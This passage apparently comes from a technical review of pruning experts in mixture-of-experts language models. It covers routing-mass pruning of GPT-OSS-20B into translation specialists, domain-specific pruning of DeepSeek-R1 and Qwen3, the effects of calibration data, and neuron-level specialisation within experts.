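The earlier cases pruned neurons, heads and layers that run on every token, so researchers needed activations, gradients or trial removals to judge which ones a task uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses a few experts for each token, and these choices show more directly which experts a task uses. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) recorded the choices while GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, was translating, then deleted the experts that contributed least.

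GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers with 32 experts each, 768 in all, and uses four experts per layer for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the feed-forward blocks hold 19.1 billion of the model's 20.9 billion parameters, nearly all of them in experts. Deleting experts can therefore make the model much smaller without changing its attention heads or token embeddings.

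### Routing mass

For each token, the router gives every expert in a layer a raw score, selects the four highest and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer then adds up the four experts' outputs in those proportions. Martin and colleagues score an expert by its average weight, which they call its routing mass:

$$m_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{i,\varepsilon}$$

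Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $w_{i,\varepsilon}$ is the weight of expert $\varepsilon$ on token $i$, or zero if the router did not select it. Suppose expert A gets a weight of 0.3 on half of the tokens, and expert B gets 0.8 on 5% of them. Their routing masses are 0.15 and 0.04, so pruning removes B first.

An existing method called REAP would do the opposite. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give its formula as

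$$S_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{|X_\varepsilon|}\sum_{x\in X_\varepsilon} g_\varepsilon(x)\,\lVert f_\varepsilon(x)\rVert$$

where $X_\varepsilon$ is the set of tokens the expert receives, $g_\varepsilon(x)$ its weight and $\lVert f_\varepsilon(x)\rVert$ the size of its output. Because REAP averages only over the tokens an expert receives, rare use does not lower the score. If all outputs have size 1, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.8. Martin and colleagues call experts like A workhorses and experts like B specialists. They suspect that small, frequent contributions keep the output stable and correctly formatted.

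The calibration data came from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. The researchers had the model translate between English and German, Japanese, Bengali or Egyptian Arabic, and recorded the router's weights over the instruction, the source text and the translation. Because they used no other kind of text, routing mass doesn't show whether an expert serves only translation or every task. The attribution scores that Michaud and colleagues computed on Python alone have the same limitation.

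### More experts in the first and last layers

Some layers may matter more for translation than others, so removing the same number of experts from every layer may not make sense. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, route the same sentences in different languages. Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and was much more similar in the middle, a pattern that *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also found. This suggests that the outer layers convert each language to and from a representation that the middle layers share.

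Martin and colleagues therefore kept more experts in layers where routing depends more on language. Let $p$ be the distribution of routing mass over a layer's experts for a sentence in the target language, and $q$ the distribution for the same sentence in English. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r), \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

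where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the digit experiment. With logarithms to base 2, $d$ is 0 if both languages use the experts equally and 1 if they have no experts in common. The researchers averaged it over many sentences.

Every layer has to keep at least four experts, because the router selects four. The remaining places go to the layers in proportion to $d$, up to the original 32 per layer. For example, removing 75% of the experts leaves 192. The four-expert minimum accounts for 96 of these, and the other 96 average four per layer. A layer with twice the average divergence keeps 4 + 8 = 12 experts, and one with half the average keeps 4 + 2 = 6. At 87.5% sparsity, every layer has exactly four experts, and the router only sets their weights.

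### How far pruning can go without retraining

The researchers measured quality with *xCOMET* (2023), a trained metric that marks errors in a translation and gives it a score, here from 0 to 1. An output with no usable translation counted as 0. They first compared ways of choosing experts on 128 sentences. The table gives the average score for the four calibration languages, in both directions:

| Experts removed | Routing mass, uneven layers | Routing mass, equal layers | REAP, equal layers | Random, equal layers |
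|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 50% | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.801 | 0.377 |
| 62.5% | 0.818 | 0.774 | 0.626 | 0.078 |
| 68.75% | 0.753 | 0.706 | 0.347 | 0.013 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.107 | 0.008 |

The choice of pruning score mattered much more than how the remaining experts were distributed across layers. Keeping more experts in the outer layers raised translation scores by 0.02 to 0.05 at these levels, but at 75% it slightly lowered the result for translation from English (0.475 against 0.508). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, REAP did better than routing mass at the highest sparsity levels, although quality had already dropped a lot by then.

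Random pruning failed early in GPT-OSS-20B. In Llama-3.2-1B it did about as well as scored pruning, but that was measured after thousands of steps of retraining. Martin and colleagues report retraining only for models pruned by routing mass, so it is unclear how much of that method's advantage over random pruning would remain if both were retrained.

They then tested a single multilingual version more thoroughly, choosing its experts using translations from English into the four calibration languages. The next table shows averages over German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. The last two columns give the change from the original model on FLORES and on WMT24++, a second translation benchmark.

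| Experts removed | Retrained | Parameters (billions) | From English | Into English | Change, FLORES | Change, WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20.9 | 0.926 | 0.958 | | |
| 50% | No | 11.3 | 0.909 | 0.951 | −0.012 | −0.018 |
| 62.5% | No | 9.0 | 0.863 | 0.929 | −0.046 | −0.059 |
| 68.75% | No | 7.8 | 0.819 | 0.899 | −0.082 | −0.096 |
| 68.75% | Yes | 7.8 | 0.874 | 0.934 | −0.038 | −0.044 |
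| 75% | Yes | 6.6 | 0.869 | 0.936 | −0.039 | −0.041 |
| 81.25% | Yes | 5.4 | 0.847 | 0.932 | −0.052 | −0.058 |
| 87.5% | Yes | 4.2 | 0.812 | 0.930 | −0.071 | −0.083 |

Martin and colleagues call the loss of 0.012 at 50% near-negligible. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human judgments for thousands of pairs of translation systems. For a larger version of xCOMET, a gap of 0.0124 corresponded to about 80% agreement between the metric and human judges on which system was better, and a gap of 0.0274 to 95%. The versions may differ in scale, but by this standard people would usually prefer the original to the model with half its experts, if only slightly, and a loss of 0.082 would be obvious.

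The researchers chose experts using FLORES, so they also tested the pruned models on other kinds of text, including German legal documents, technical writing in Bengali, and Egyptian Arabic song lyrics, novels and subtitles. As they removed more experts, quality fell in broadly the same way as on FLORES.

### Retraining on 10,000 translations

For recovery training, the original GPT-OSS-20B translated English passages into German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, and the pruned model learned to reproduce these translations. This distillation is simpler than in the digit experiment because the student trains only on the teacher's finished text, not its probabilities. The researchers updated all the remaining weights because they thought lighter methods like LoRA would not be enough to replace whole missing experts.

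Retraining on ten thousand examples more than halved the loss at 68.75% sparsity, from 0.082 to 0.038. The effect was much larger at 87.5% sparsity, where the model failed on every input before retraining and scored 0.871 on average afterwards. That is higher than the 68.75% model scored without retraining.

Martin and colleagues also tried retraining on the human translations in FLORES and conclude that distillation works better overall, though this depends on the sparsity. For the five languages tested with both methods, the average scores were the same at 75% sparsity (0.902), but at 87.5% distillation averaged 0.871 and retraining on FLORES averaged 0.833.

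The results don't support the abstract's general claim that a very short fine-tuning recovers baseline performance with 75% of the experts removed. The average loss at that level was 0.039 on FLORES and 0.041 on WMT24++, both larger than the gap at which Kocmi and colleagues found 95% agreement with human judges. None of the detailed results at 75% fully matches the original. German into English came closest, with the distilled model scoring 0.972, which is 0.005 below the original. The other four languages lost between 0.012 and 0.062 when translated into English, and translation from English into German lost 0.018.

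The average also leaves out Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, the two calibration languages with the largest losses. Martin and colleagues report results for them only after retraining on human translations. At 75% sparsity, scores for translation from English fell by 0.079 for Bengali and 0.102 for Egyptian Arabic, compared with 0.017 for German. The loss at that sparsity is therefore small for some widely used languages but not for all the languages the researchers chose.

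### Stable output or translation ability

Martin and colleagues think that retraining restored the model's ability to complete the task more than its ability to translate. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers, and has to mark where its final answer begins. Heavily pruned versions produced malformed text, looped or never gave a final answer, much as the pruned Qwen models often failed to stop. When the pruned GPT-OSS versions did finish, their translations could still score highly.

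A modest rate of such failures could explain a large drop in the average. If a model fails on 9% of sentences and translates the rest as well as the original, at 0.942, it averages 0.857, almost exactly the 0.859 that GPT-OSS-20B scored with 68.75% of its experts removed and no retraining. But the researchers acknowledge that the successful outputs are a biased sample. A damaged model may be more likely to finish the easy sentences, which would make its remaining ability look better than it is.

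Retraining also improved translation into English, from 0.899 to 0.934 at 68.75%, even though all of the distilled examples were translations from English. This supports their view, because the model must have regained something useful in both directions, such as following the instruction and ending its answer properly. Ten thousand examples would also be very few for teaching a model to translate five languages from scratch.

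But unstable output probably doesn't explain all of the loss that remained. In the retrained model with 87.5% of its experts removed, translation into English was only 0.028 worse than in the original, while translation from English was 0.114 worse. The loss was 0.053 for German and 0.181 for Russian. The model had become worse at writing Russian, unless it still failed to finish much more often in that language. A control could separate the two effects by retraining the pruned model on short English questions and answers in the same format, without translations. Any improvement in translation would then come from more stable output.

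### Languages outside the calibration data

Russian, Spanish and Mandarin played no part in choosing the experts. Before retraining, their scores nevertheless fell at about the same rate as those of the four calibration languages. Choosing experts from a single language also worked fairly well for the other three. (The results after distillation don't test this kind of transfer, because the retraining data included all three new languages.)

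One reason is that different languages led to much the same selection of experts. Martin and colleagues measured the overlap of two sets of retained experts by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. They reported an overlap of about 0.6 with 75% of the experts removed, which matches the figure for all four sets together, 0.576. Pairs of languages averaged 0.740, which means that two sets of 192 experts have about 163 in common. Random selections with the same number of experts in each layer would overlap by only 0.161 for pairs and 0.011 for all four.

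A model trained only for translation gave quite different results. Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022), in *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, pruned the largest version of Meta's NLLB-200, which translates between 202 languages and has 1,536 experts. With 75% of the experts removed, those kept for different target languages in the decoder, the part that produces the translation, overlapped by only 0.13 to 0.39, compared with about 0.14 for two random quarters. Removing 80% without retraining barely lowered quality if the experts were chosen separately for each language. With the same experts kept for all languages, the pruned model did worse than a 3.3-billion-parameter version that has no experts.

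GPT-OSS-20B may have fewer experts for individual languages than NLLB-200 because its training text was mostly English, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. Bandarkar and colleagues found that general models tend to send non-English text to a small group of experts in the last layers, and several languages might share that group. NLLB-200 also has four times as many experts per layer, which leaves more room for specialisation.

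Pruning for one language can badly damage another even when the two share most of their experts, as Rasymas and Kvedaras showed with English and Lithuanian. They pruned four mixture-of-experts models with REAP, using ordinary text instead of translations as calibration data. The experts kept with English calibration and those kept with Lithuanian calibration overlapped by 90–94%. Yet removing 25% of the experts using English calibration lowered reading comprehension by a median of 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In one model, Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing, while English accuracy fell by one point. Calibrating on Lithuanian text prevented most of the damage.

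The few experts that differed were evidently very important. In the last layers, eight experts received 55–72% of the expert selections for Lithuanian text, compared with 19–39% for English, and calibrating on English removed some of those eight. Martin and colleagues partly guard against this by calibrating on several languages and keeping more experts in layers where routing depends on language. But their three new languages are all widely used, and they say their finding applies "at least for these high-resource languages". An engineer who needs Lithuanian would be safer including it in the calibration data.

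### Removing the most-used experts

Good translation after pruning shows that the remaining experts, together with the attention heads, are sufficient, but not that they are necessary, since a redundant model might have translated well with a different selection. To test this, Martin and colleagues reversed their method. In one run they removed the experts with the highest routing mass first, and in another they kept fewer experts in the layers where routing depends most on language.

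Removing the high-scoring experts damaged translation more than removing random ones, and reversing the distribution over layers damaged it more than pruning all layers equally. The model collapsed earliest when both the expert ranking and the layer distribution were reversed. Many of the experts that the normal method keeps must therefore matter for translation, but the researchers did not remove them one at a time to find out which.

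The control is weaker evidence that these experts are specific to translation. An expert with high routing mass on translations may be one the router uses heavily for all text, in which case removing it would hurt performance on every task. When Siam and colleagues removed the neurons most selective for mathematics, they also checked the distractor tasks and found that the outputs changed little. A similar check here would show whether the reversed pruning destroys only translation or the whole model.

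### Dedicated translators and memory

Martin and colleagues compared their models with two dedicated translators. TranslateGemma-4B has 4.3 billion parameters, and the smaller NLLB-200 model has 3.3 billion.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | FLORES | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, unpruned | 20.9 | 0.942 | 0.830 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 75% removed, retrained | 6.6 | 0.902 | 0.789 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 87.5% removed, retrained | 4.2 | 0.871 | 0.747 |
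| TranslateGemma-4B | 4.3 | 0.945 | 0.852 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 | 0.918 | 0.784 |

TranslateGemma-4B scored higher than the unpruned GPT-OSS-20B and far higher than the pruned model of about the same size. The version with 75% of its experts removed scored about the same as NLLB-200, slightly lower on FLORES and slightly higher on WMT24++, but has twice as many parameters. Someone who only wants a small translator therefore has better options than these pruned models.

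The dedicated models received much more translation training. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3, a general model, for 200,000 steps of 64 examples, then applying reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning used well over a thousand times as many examples as the pruned models received. The reinforcement learning rewarded high scores on automatic metrics other than xCOMET, which might also have raised xCOMET scores. Martin and colleagues see pruning as a complement to such training and suggest combining the two. Their comparison doesn't show how good a pruned model would be after the same amount of translation training.

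The memory saved depends on how the weights are stored. At 16 bits per weight, GPT-OSS-20B takes about 39 GiB, and removing 75% of its experts reduces this to about 12 GiB. But OpenAI released the model with its experts compressed to about 4 bits per weight, and that version takes 12.8 GiB, so the pruned model at 16 bits is hardly smaller than the complete model as released. If the remaining experts were compressed in the same way, the pruned model would take roughly 5.7 GiB, 55% less than the released model. The saving is below 75% because the attention heads and embeddings stay at full size.

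Martin and colleagues tried using fewer than four experts per token to save computation as well as memory, but their early attempts suggest that the router would need more training to adapt.

### Why translation may need so few experts

Translation should be easier to isolate than most skills, partly because the source text supplies the content, so a translation model needs less stored knowledge than one that answers questions. Martin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attention mattered more for translation than feed-forward blocks did. Expert pruning leaves attention intact, so it may spare the part of the model that matters most for translation. A task that relies on facts stored in the experts might not tolerate the same cuts.

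OpenAI also trained GPT-OSS-20B with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, so many of its experts may do work that translation rarely needs. Bandarkar and colleagues looked for this kind of division between experts in four models. They called an expert specialised if the share of tokens that activated it was at least 30 percentage points higher on one kind of text than on general English text. In all four models, no expert was specialised both for a non-English language and for mathematics or medicine.

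This is the best evidence that translation and other skills use different experts, but the test for specialisation was strict. In the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B, only nine experts passed the threshold for mathematics. An expert that is moderately active on both mathematics and foreign text would not count as specialised for either. An expert that is very active on everything would not count either, because its activity differs little between texts. Pruning by routing mass tends to keep these general experts, and translation and mathematics may overlap in them.

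A skill can need few experts and still not be separable from other skills. If translation and mathematics need the same quarter of the experts, pruning for translation gives a small model that can still do mathematics.

### Skills other than translation

Martin and colleagues tested the pruned models only on translation. The models are much smaller than the original, but nobody has shown that they are narrow. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) tested a model pruned for coding both on code, where perplexity rose by 2.1%, and on general chat, where it rose by 131%.

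One reason to expect a similar loss here is that the method removes most experts from the middle layers, where Bandarkar and colleagues found that the routing of mathematical and medical text differs most from that of general text. But a translator has to handle every subject, and translating technical Bengali requires at least the vocabulary of science in two languages, and possibly some understanding of the science. The pruned models also keep all their attention heads and still reason in writing before they answer.

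OpenAI reports that the original model, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 85.3% on MMLU and 92.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, which is high enough for losses to be easy to see. Running the same tests on the version with 75% of its experts removed would show how much performance it lost. A relearning test would show whether it still has abilities that were hidden by looping and missing answers.

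## Mathematics, code and other domains in mixture-of-experts models

Unlike Martin and colleagues, some researchers who pruned models for mathematics, programming or science also measured what the models could still do outside the chosen domain. If each domain had its own experts, an engineer could delete the rest and get a narrow model with little loss of performance on the target task.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. The full model needs two servers with eight H800 processors each. With half its experts removed, it fits on one server, and the same hardware processes about three times as much text.

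### Choosing experts from 25 examples

Their method, EASY-EP, runs the model on 25 questions from a domain and scores every expert on both the questions and the model's own answers. The score of expert $\varepsilon$ is

$$I_\varepsilon=\sum_t g_{\varepsilon,t}\,\lVert e_{\varepsilon,t}\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(h_t,\tilde h_t)\bigr)$$

where $g_{\varepsilon,t}$ is the router's weight for the expert on token $t$, $e_{\varepsilon,t}$ is the expert's output, and $h_t$ and $\tilde h_t$ are the residual stream before and after the layer's experts add their outputs. The first two factors, which REAP also uses, measure how much the expert adds. The last gives more weight to tokens whose representation the experts change a lot. If an expert has a weight of 0.4 and an output of size 5, it gains 1 point on a token with a cosine of 0.5 but only 0.02 on one with a cosine of 0.99. Because EASY-EP adds up the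 scores instead of averaging them, it favours frequently used experts, as routing mass does.

After keeping just the quarter of its experts chosen by this score, the model still solved 72.8% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 2.7% when the experts were chosen by the router's weights alone.

A small sample was enough to get a stable selection of experts. Dong and colleagues ranked the experts by router weight on different numbers of programming problems and kept the top 128 per layer. With five problems they identified over 90% of the critical experts, and with 25 they identified 99%. These percentages measure agreement between samples, so they show that more examples would hardly change the selection, not that it contains everything programming needs. The experts chosen from four sets of mathematics problems overlapped by more than 84%, compared with about 50% for two randomly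 chosen halves of the experts. All four sets came from competitions, so the overlap doesn't show that the same experts would work for school arithmetic or university proofs.

### Experts important to only one domain

Among the 16 experts with the most router weight in each layer, mathematics, science and programming had few in common. The top 128 overlapped more, especially in the early layers. Dong and colleagues then removed the experts that were in the top 128 for one domain but not for the other two. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench:

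| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Important only to mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Important only to science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Important only to programming | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each removal mainly hurt the intended domain, so DeepSeek-R1 has experts that matter much more to one domain than to the others. (Changes of two points on AIME 2024 mean little, since it has only 30 problems.) But the model kept 83% to 88% of its original score in the domain that lost its exclusive experts. When the researchers chose the exclusive experts by EASY-EP scores instead, programming accuracy fell by only one point.

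Most of each skill therefore survived the removal of experts that ranked highly only for its domain. The skill may depend largely on shared experts, or the router may have redirected tokens to adequate replacements. In either case, removing these experts does little damage to other domains but leaves most of the unwanted skill in place.

### Accuracy outside the chosen domain

Narrowing a model to one domain goes further, because it removes every expert outside the top half for that domain. The next table shows DeepSeek-R1 with 128 experts per layer, which EASY-EP chose using either one domain or all six together. In the agent test, the model has to carry out tasks in a computer's operating system. None of the pruned models was retrained.

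| Experts chosen for | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Agent tasks | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |
| All six domains | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 91.2 | 58.0 |

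Pruning for one domain barely affected performance in that domain but made the model considerably narrower. The model pruned for programming lost half of its mathematics score and about two thirds of the margin by which its science score on GPQA exceeded the 25% expected from guessing. Scores fell less in related domains. The model pruned for science kept 84% of its mathematics score and 82% of its medical score, which Dong and colleagues attribute to core reasoning experts that several domains need.

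The last row weakens the case for separate experts. A single selection that kept half of the model came close to the full model's scores in mathematics, programming, science and medicine, and retained most of its ability on agent tasks. Only finance did badly. The mathematics model could therefore have kept its medical ability with 128 experts per layer, but it lost that ability because the scores used to choose its experts left out medicine. Someone who wants a smaller model could keep several domains and lose a few points in each, while someone who wants to remove medicine has to choose experts for that purpose.

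Pruning may also have removed less knowledge than the losses suggest. DeepSeek-R1's score on medicine fell from 92.7% to 26.6% when it kept only a quarter of its experts, chosen using medical questions. The score of DeepSeek-V3-0324, a related model not trained for long reasoning, fell only from 87.5% to 84.6%. Dong and colleagues suspect that heavily pruned reasoning models keep much of their ability in a domain but can no longer sustain long answers. The same problem may partly explain low scores outside the chosen domain, in which case brief retraining on unrelated reasoning problems might restore them.

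The coding specialist in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, whose perplexity on general chat more than doubled, shows a similar trade-off. With half of its 256 experts per layer removed, it scored 89.6% on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, against 89.0% before, but lost 4.5 points on MBPP+, another programming test. Under heavier pruning, perplexity stopped indicating whether a model could complete a function correctly. The version with 25% of the experts was past that point, yet it predicted code slightly better than the one with 37.5%. Michaud and colleagues' pruned Python models might also be worse at completing functions than their perplexity suggests.

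### Choosing experts that reproduce a layer's output

EASY-EP scores experts separately, so it can't tell when two large contributions cancel each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, instead build up the set of experts one at a time. Let $Y$ be the layer's original output on the calibration text and $V_\varepsilon$ the part that expert $\varepsilon$ contributes. The residual $R$ is what remains of $Y$ after subtracting the contributions of the experts chosen so far. The next expert is the one with the largest

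$$\Delta_\varepsilon = 2\langle R, V_\varepsilon\rangle-\lVert V_\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

which is exactly how much adding it reduces the squared size of the residual.

Suppose three experts contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer's output is (0, 1). A ranking by size would keep one of the first two, even though they cancel out. At the start, $R$ is (0, 1) and the three values of $\Delta$ are −9, −9 and 1, so OMP-MoE picks the third expert and reproduces the output exactly. OMP-MoE can also keep more experts in some layers than in others, depending on how well the chosen experts reproduce a layer's output and how much of the router's weight they originally received.

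Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B. With half of the experts removed and mathematical text for calibration, the pruned model scored 89.8% on GSM8K, against 89.1% for the full model. With code for calibration, it scored 89.6% on HumanEval, against 93.3% for the full model, a difference of six problems out of 164. REAP and EASY-EP did almost as well with the same calibration text, scoring 89.5% and 88.8% on GSM8K and 87.8% and 87.2% on HumanEval.

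The results show that half the experts are enough for each of these tests. The researchers report no HumanEval score for the mathematics version and no GSM8K score for the coding version, so the results don't establish that either model is narrow.

### How calibration text decides what survives

The choice of calibration text mattered much more than the choice of method. When Li and colleagues calibrated OMP-MoE on Wikipedia instead of mathematics, the model's GSM8K score at the same sparsity fell from 89.8% to 53.1%. The Wikipedia-calibrated model still kept 93.3% of the original's average accuracy on six general benchmarks, so those benchmarks barely reflected the damage to its mathematics.

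For DeepSeek-R1, even text about the right subject was not enough. Dong and colleagues used EASY-EP to remove half of the experts with four kinds of calibration text:

| Calibration text | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the model's own answers | 79.2 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| Questions alone | 66.0 | 50.9 | 70.8 |
| Pre-training text from the same domain | 29.3 | 38.3 | 66.2 |
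| General web pages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 |

A model solving a mathematics problem writes long chains of reasoning, which look very different from a textbook or a web page. The experts it needs seem to depend on the kind of text as well as the subject.

But the choice of calibration data doesn't always matter this much. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned GPT-OSS-20B by keeping the experts in each layer that best reproduced its original output. Calibrating on competition mathematics gave 40.8% on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, and 58.5% on MMLU. Calibrating on general web text gave 38.9% and 61.7%. Each dataset did better on the test it matched, but only by two or three points. For seven widely used languages, calibrating in English also worked about as well as calibrating in the test language,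 until the pruning became severe.

Salim and colleagues conclude that expert pruning is more robust to the calibration sample than engineers assume. But their tests were probably easier on the pruned models. The unpruned model scored only 56.3% on MMLU, far below the 85.3% it reaches at its highest reasoning setting, so it may have had little chance to reason before answering. Their conclusion is also limited to moderate pruning, where a broad sample keeps most of the experts for any subject. Even then it has exceptions, such as the damage to Lithuanian that Rasymas and Kvedaras found.

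The sample's size matters much less than its content. Salim and colleagues saw no consistent gain from larger samples, and the Qwen3 model's general accuracy stayed between 63.5% and 64.3% whether OMP-MoE used 16 or 256 passages from Wikipedia.

### The dispute over expert specialisation

Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise in subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that they do. It groups the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, then measures whether the router sends an expert text from particular clusters and whether the expert's output makes tokens from those clusters more likely. A domain expert should score high on both measures. The second is needed because an expert that receives medical text may still have a general effect on that text, in which case it isn't a medical specialist.

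Other researchers think that routing mostly reflects individual tokens and grammar. An expert that receives many commas or verbs might appear to specialise in a subject where those are common. Dong and colleagues suggest that the size of the experts matters. The earlier Mixtral model, with eight large experts per layer, seemed to divide text mainly by syntax, while DeepSeek-R1's 256 smaller experts leave more room for specialisation.

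Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for an answer inside the experts. They studied six models, with 60 to 256 experts per layer and 512 to 1,536 neurons per expert. Their score, called RAMP, measures how much neuron $n$ adds to the residual stream on text from domain $d$:

$$I_n(d)=\lVert w_n\rVert\sqrt{\sum_{t}\left(p_t\,a_{n,t}\right)^2}$$

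Here $a_{n,t}$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p_t$ is the router's weight for its expert (zero if the router didn't choose that expert), and $w_n$ holds the neuron's out-weights. A neuron with out-weights of size 2 and an activation of 3 on four tokens, each with a router weight of 0.5, scores $2\sqrt{4\times1.5^2}=6$.

The text came in nine groups: code, plus free-text and multiple-choice versions of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. For each group, Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random sets. So the groups rely on substantially different neurons, but still share two to four times as many as chance would produce.

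### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Part of this pattern comes from the router, because a neuron scores highly only if its expert receives tokens. If routing were the only difference between the domains, each expert's neurons would have the same order of importance for all of them. For example, if an expert had 60 neurons in the mathematics set and 40 in the code set, all 40 code neurons would be among the 60 for mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found that the actual overlap across all experts was only 31–63% of what routing alone would produce, so different domains also use different neurons within the same expert.

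An expert can appear to serve both mathematics and code because the router sends it both, even though many of its neurons matter mainly to one or the other. Deleting the whole expert damages both skills, but removing only its code neurons might spare the mathematics.

The specialised neurons are unevenly distributed across experts, which explains why other researchers find domain experts. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that were in the top set for exactly one group and looked for experts that held significantly more of a group's exclusive neurons than expected. These experts made up 13–23% of the total but held 66–83% of the group's exclusive neurons. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they received 40% of the router's selections on text from that group and 14% on other text. In the older Qwen1.5 model, the two shares were much closer, at 27% and 23%.

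Which tokens appeared in the samples explained some of the sharing but little of the specialisation. When the researchers counted only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every sample, different groups shared more neurons, but the gap between overlap within a group and overlap across groups was still 74–91% as large. The same common token therefore involves different neurons in a medical text and in a program.

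The exclusive neurons made up 28–40% of a group's top set. Nine random sets of this size would overlap less, leaving about 60% of each set exclusive, which suggests that the groups share neurons. The exclusive share also depends on how the groups and the cutoff are defined. It leaves out neurons that serve mathematics in both formats and includes those that narrowly miss another group's top set. With a cutoff of 1% instead of 6.25%, it rises to 47–64%.

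### Removing one domain's top neurons

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models need these neurons by zeroing the top 10% for one group at a time. Without the code neurons, all six models scored at most 0.4% on HumanEval and MBPP. Without either set of mathematics neurons, they scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K. Removing a random 10% never lowered a score by more than 16 points, so the near-zero scores depend on which neurons are removed.

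The reported results cover each damaged model only on the matching domain. Testing on other domains too would have made this an excellent measure of entanglement. The top 10% of neurons for code includes some that every domain needs, so removing them might also have destroyed the model's mathematics and English.

Averaged over several cutoffs, the free-text and multiple-choice versions of a subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons. Yet removing the multiple-choice mathematics neurons also destroyed the ability to solve GSM8K problems in free text. This is indirect evidence that a partial overlap can be enough for one removal to ruin both tasks, which makes the 15–24% overlap between groups less reassuring. The damage did not always carry over to the other format. In Qwen3.5, removing the neurons for free Chinese text lowered the score on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese,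 only from 84.4% to 76.8%, while removing the multiple-choice neurons lowered it to 37.4%.

A fuller test would run every damaged model on every benchmark, then repeat the removals using only neurons exclusive to one domain. If removing the neurons exclusive to mathematics severely reduced mathematics scores but not code scores, an engineer could separate the two skills much more completely than Dong and colleagues did with whole experts.

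### Pruning neurons across experts

Zhou and colleagues also used the score in a pruning method, RAMPr, which keeps the most important neurons wherever they are instead of deleting whole experts. They aimed to preserve eleven domains at once rather than narrow the model. One version adds up a neuron's scores over all domains. The other divides each score by the domain's total and then takes the neuron's highest share, so that a neuron vital to one domain can be kept even if it isn't used in the others. RAMPr also reduces the computation per token, because the remaining experts become thinner.

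With a quarter of the neurons removed and no retraining, the first version kept 91–98% of the original performance. Removing a random quarter from Qwen3-30B-A3B left it with at most 0.6% on HumanEval, MBPP and MATH-500, so the scores used to choose neurons matter before retraining. At 50% sparsity, however, RAMPr kept only 61% of the same model's original performance, while a version pruned with the coarser REAP method kept 77%. The comparison used REAP models that others had published, so differences in calibration may explain some of the gap.

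Changing the calibration text shifted the damage from free-text tasks to multiple-choice ones. When Zhou and colleagues calibrated that model on the five free-text domains alone, its MBPP score rose from 4.0% to 66.8% and its HumanEval score from 0.6% to 63.4%. Multiple-choice tasks kept 80% of their original performance, down from roughly 91%, judging by the reported averages. At this sparsity, keeping the neurons one format needed meant removing neurons the other needed, even within the same subjects.

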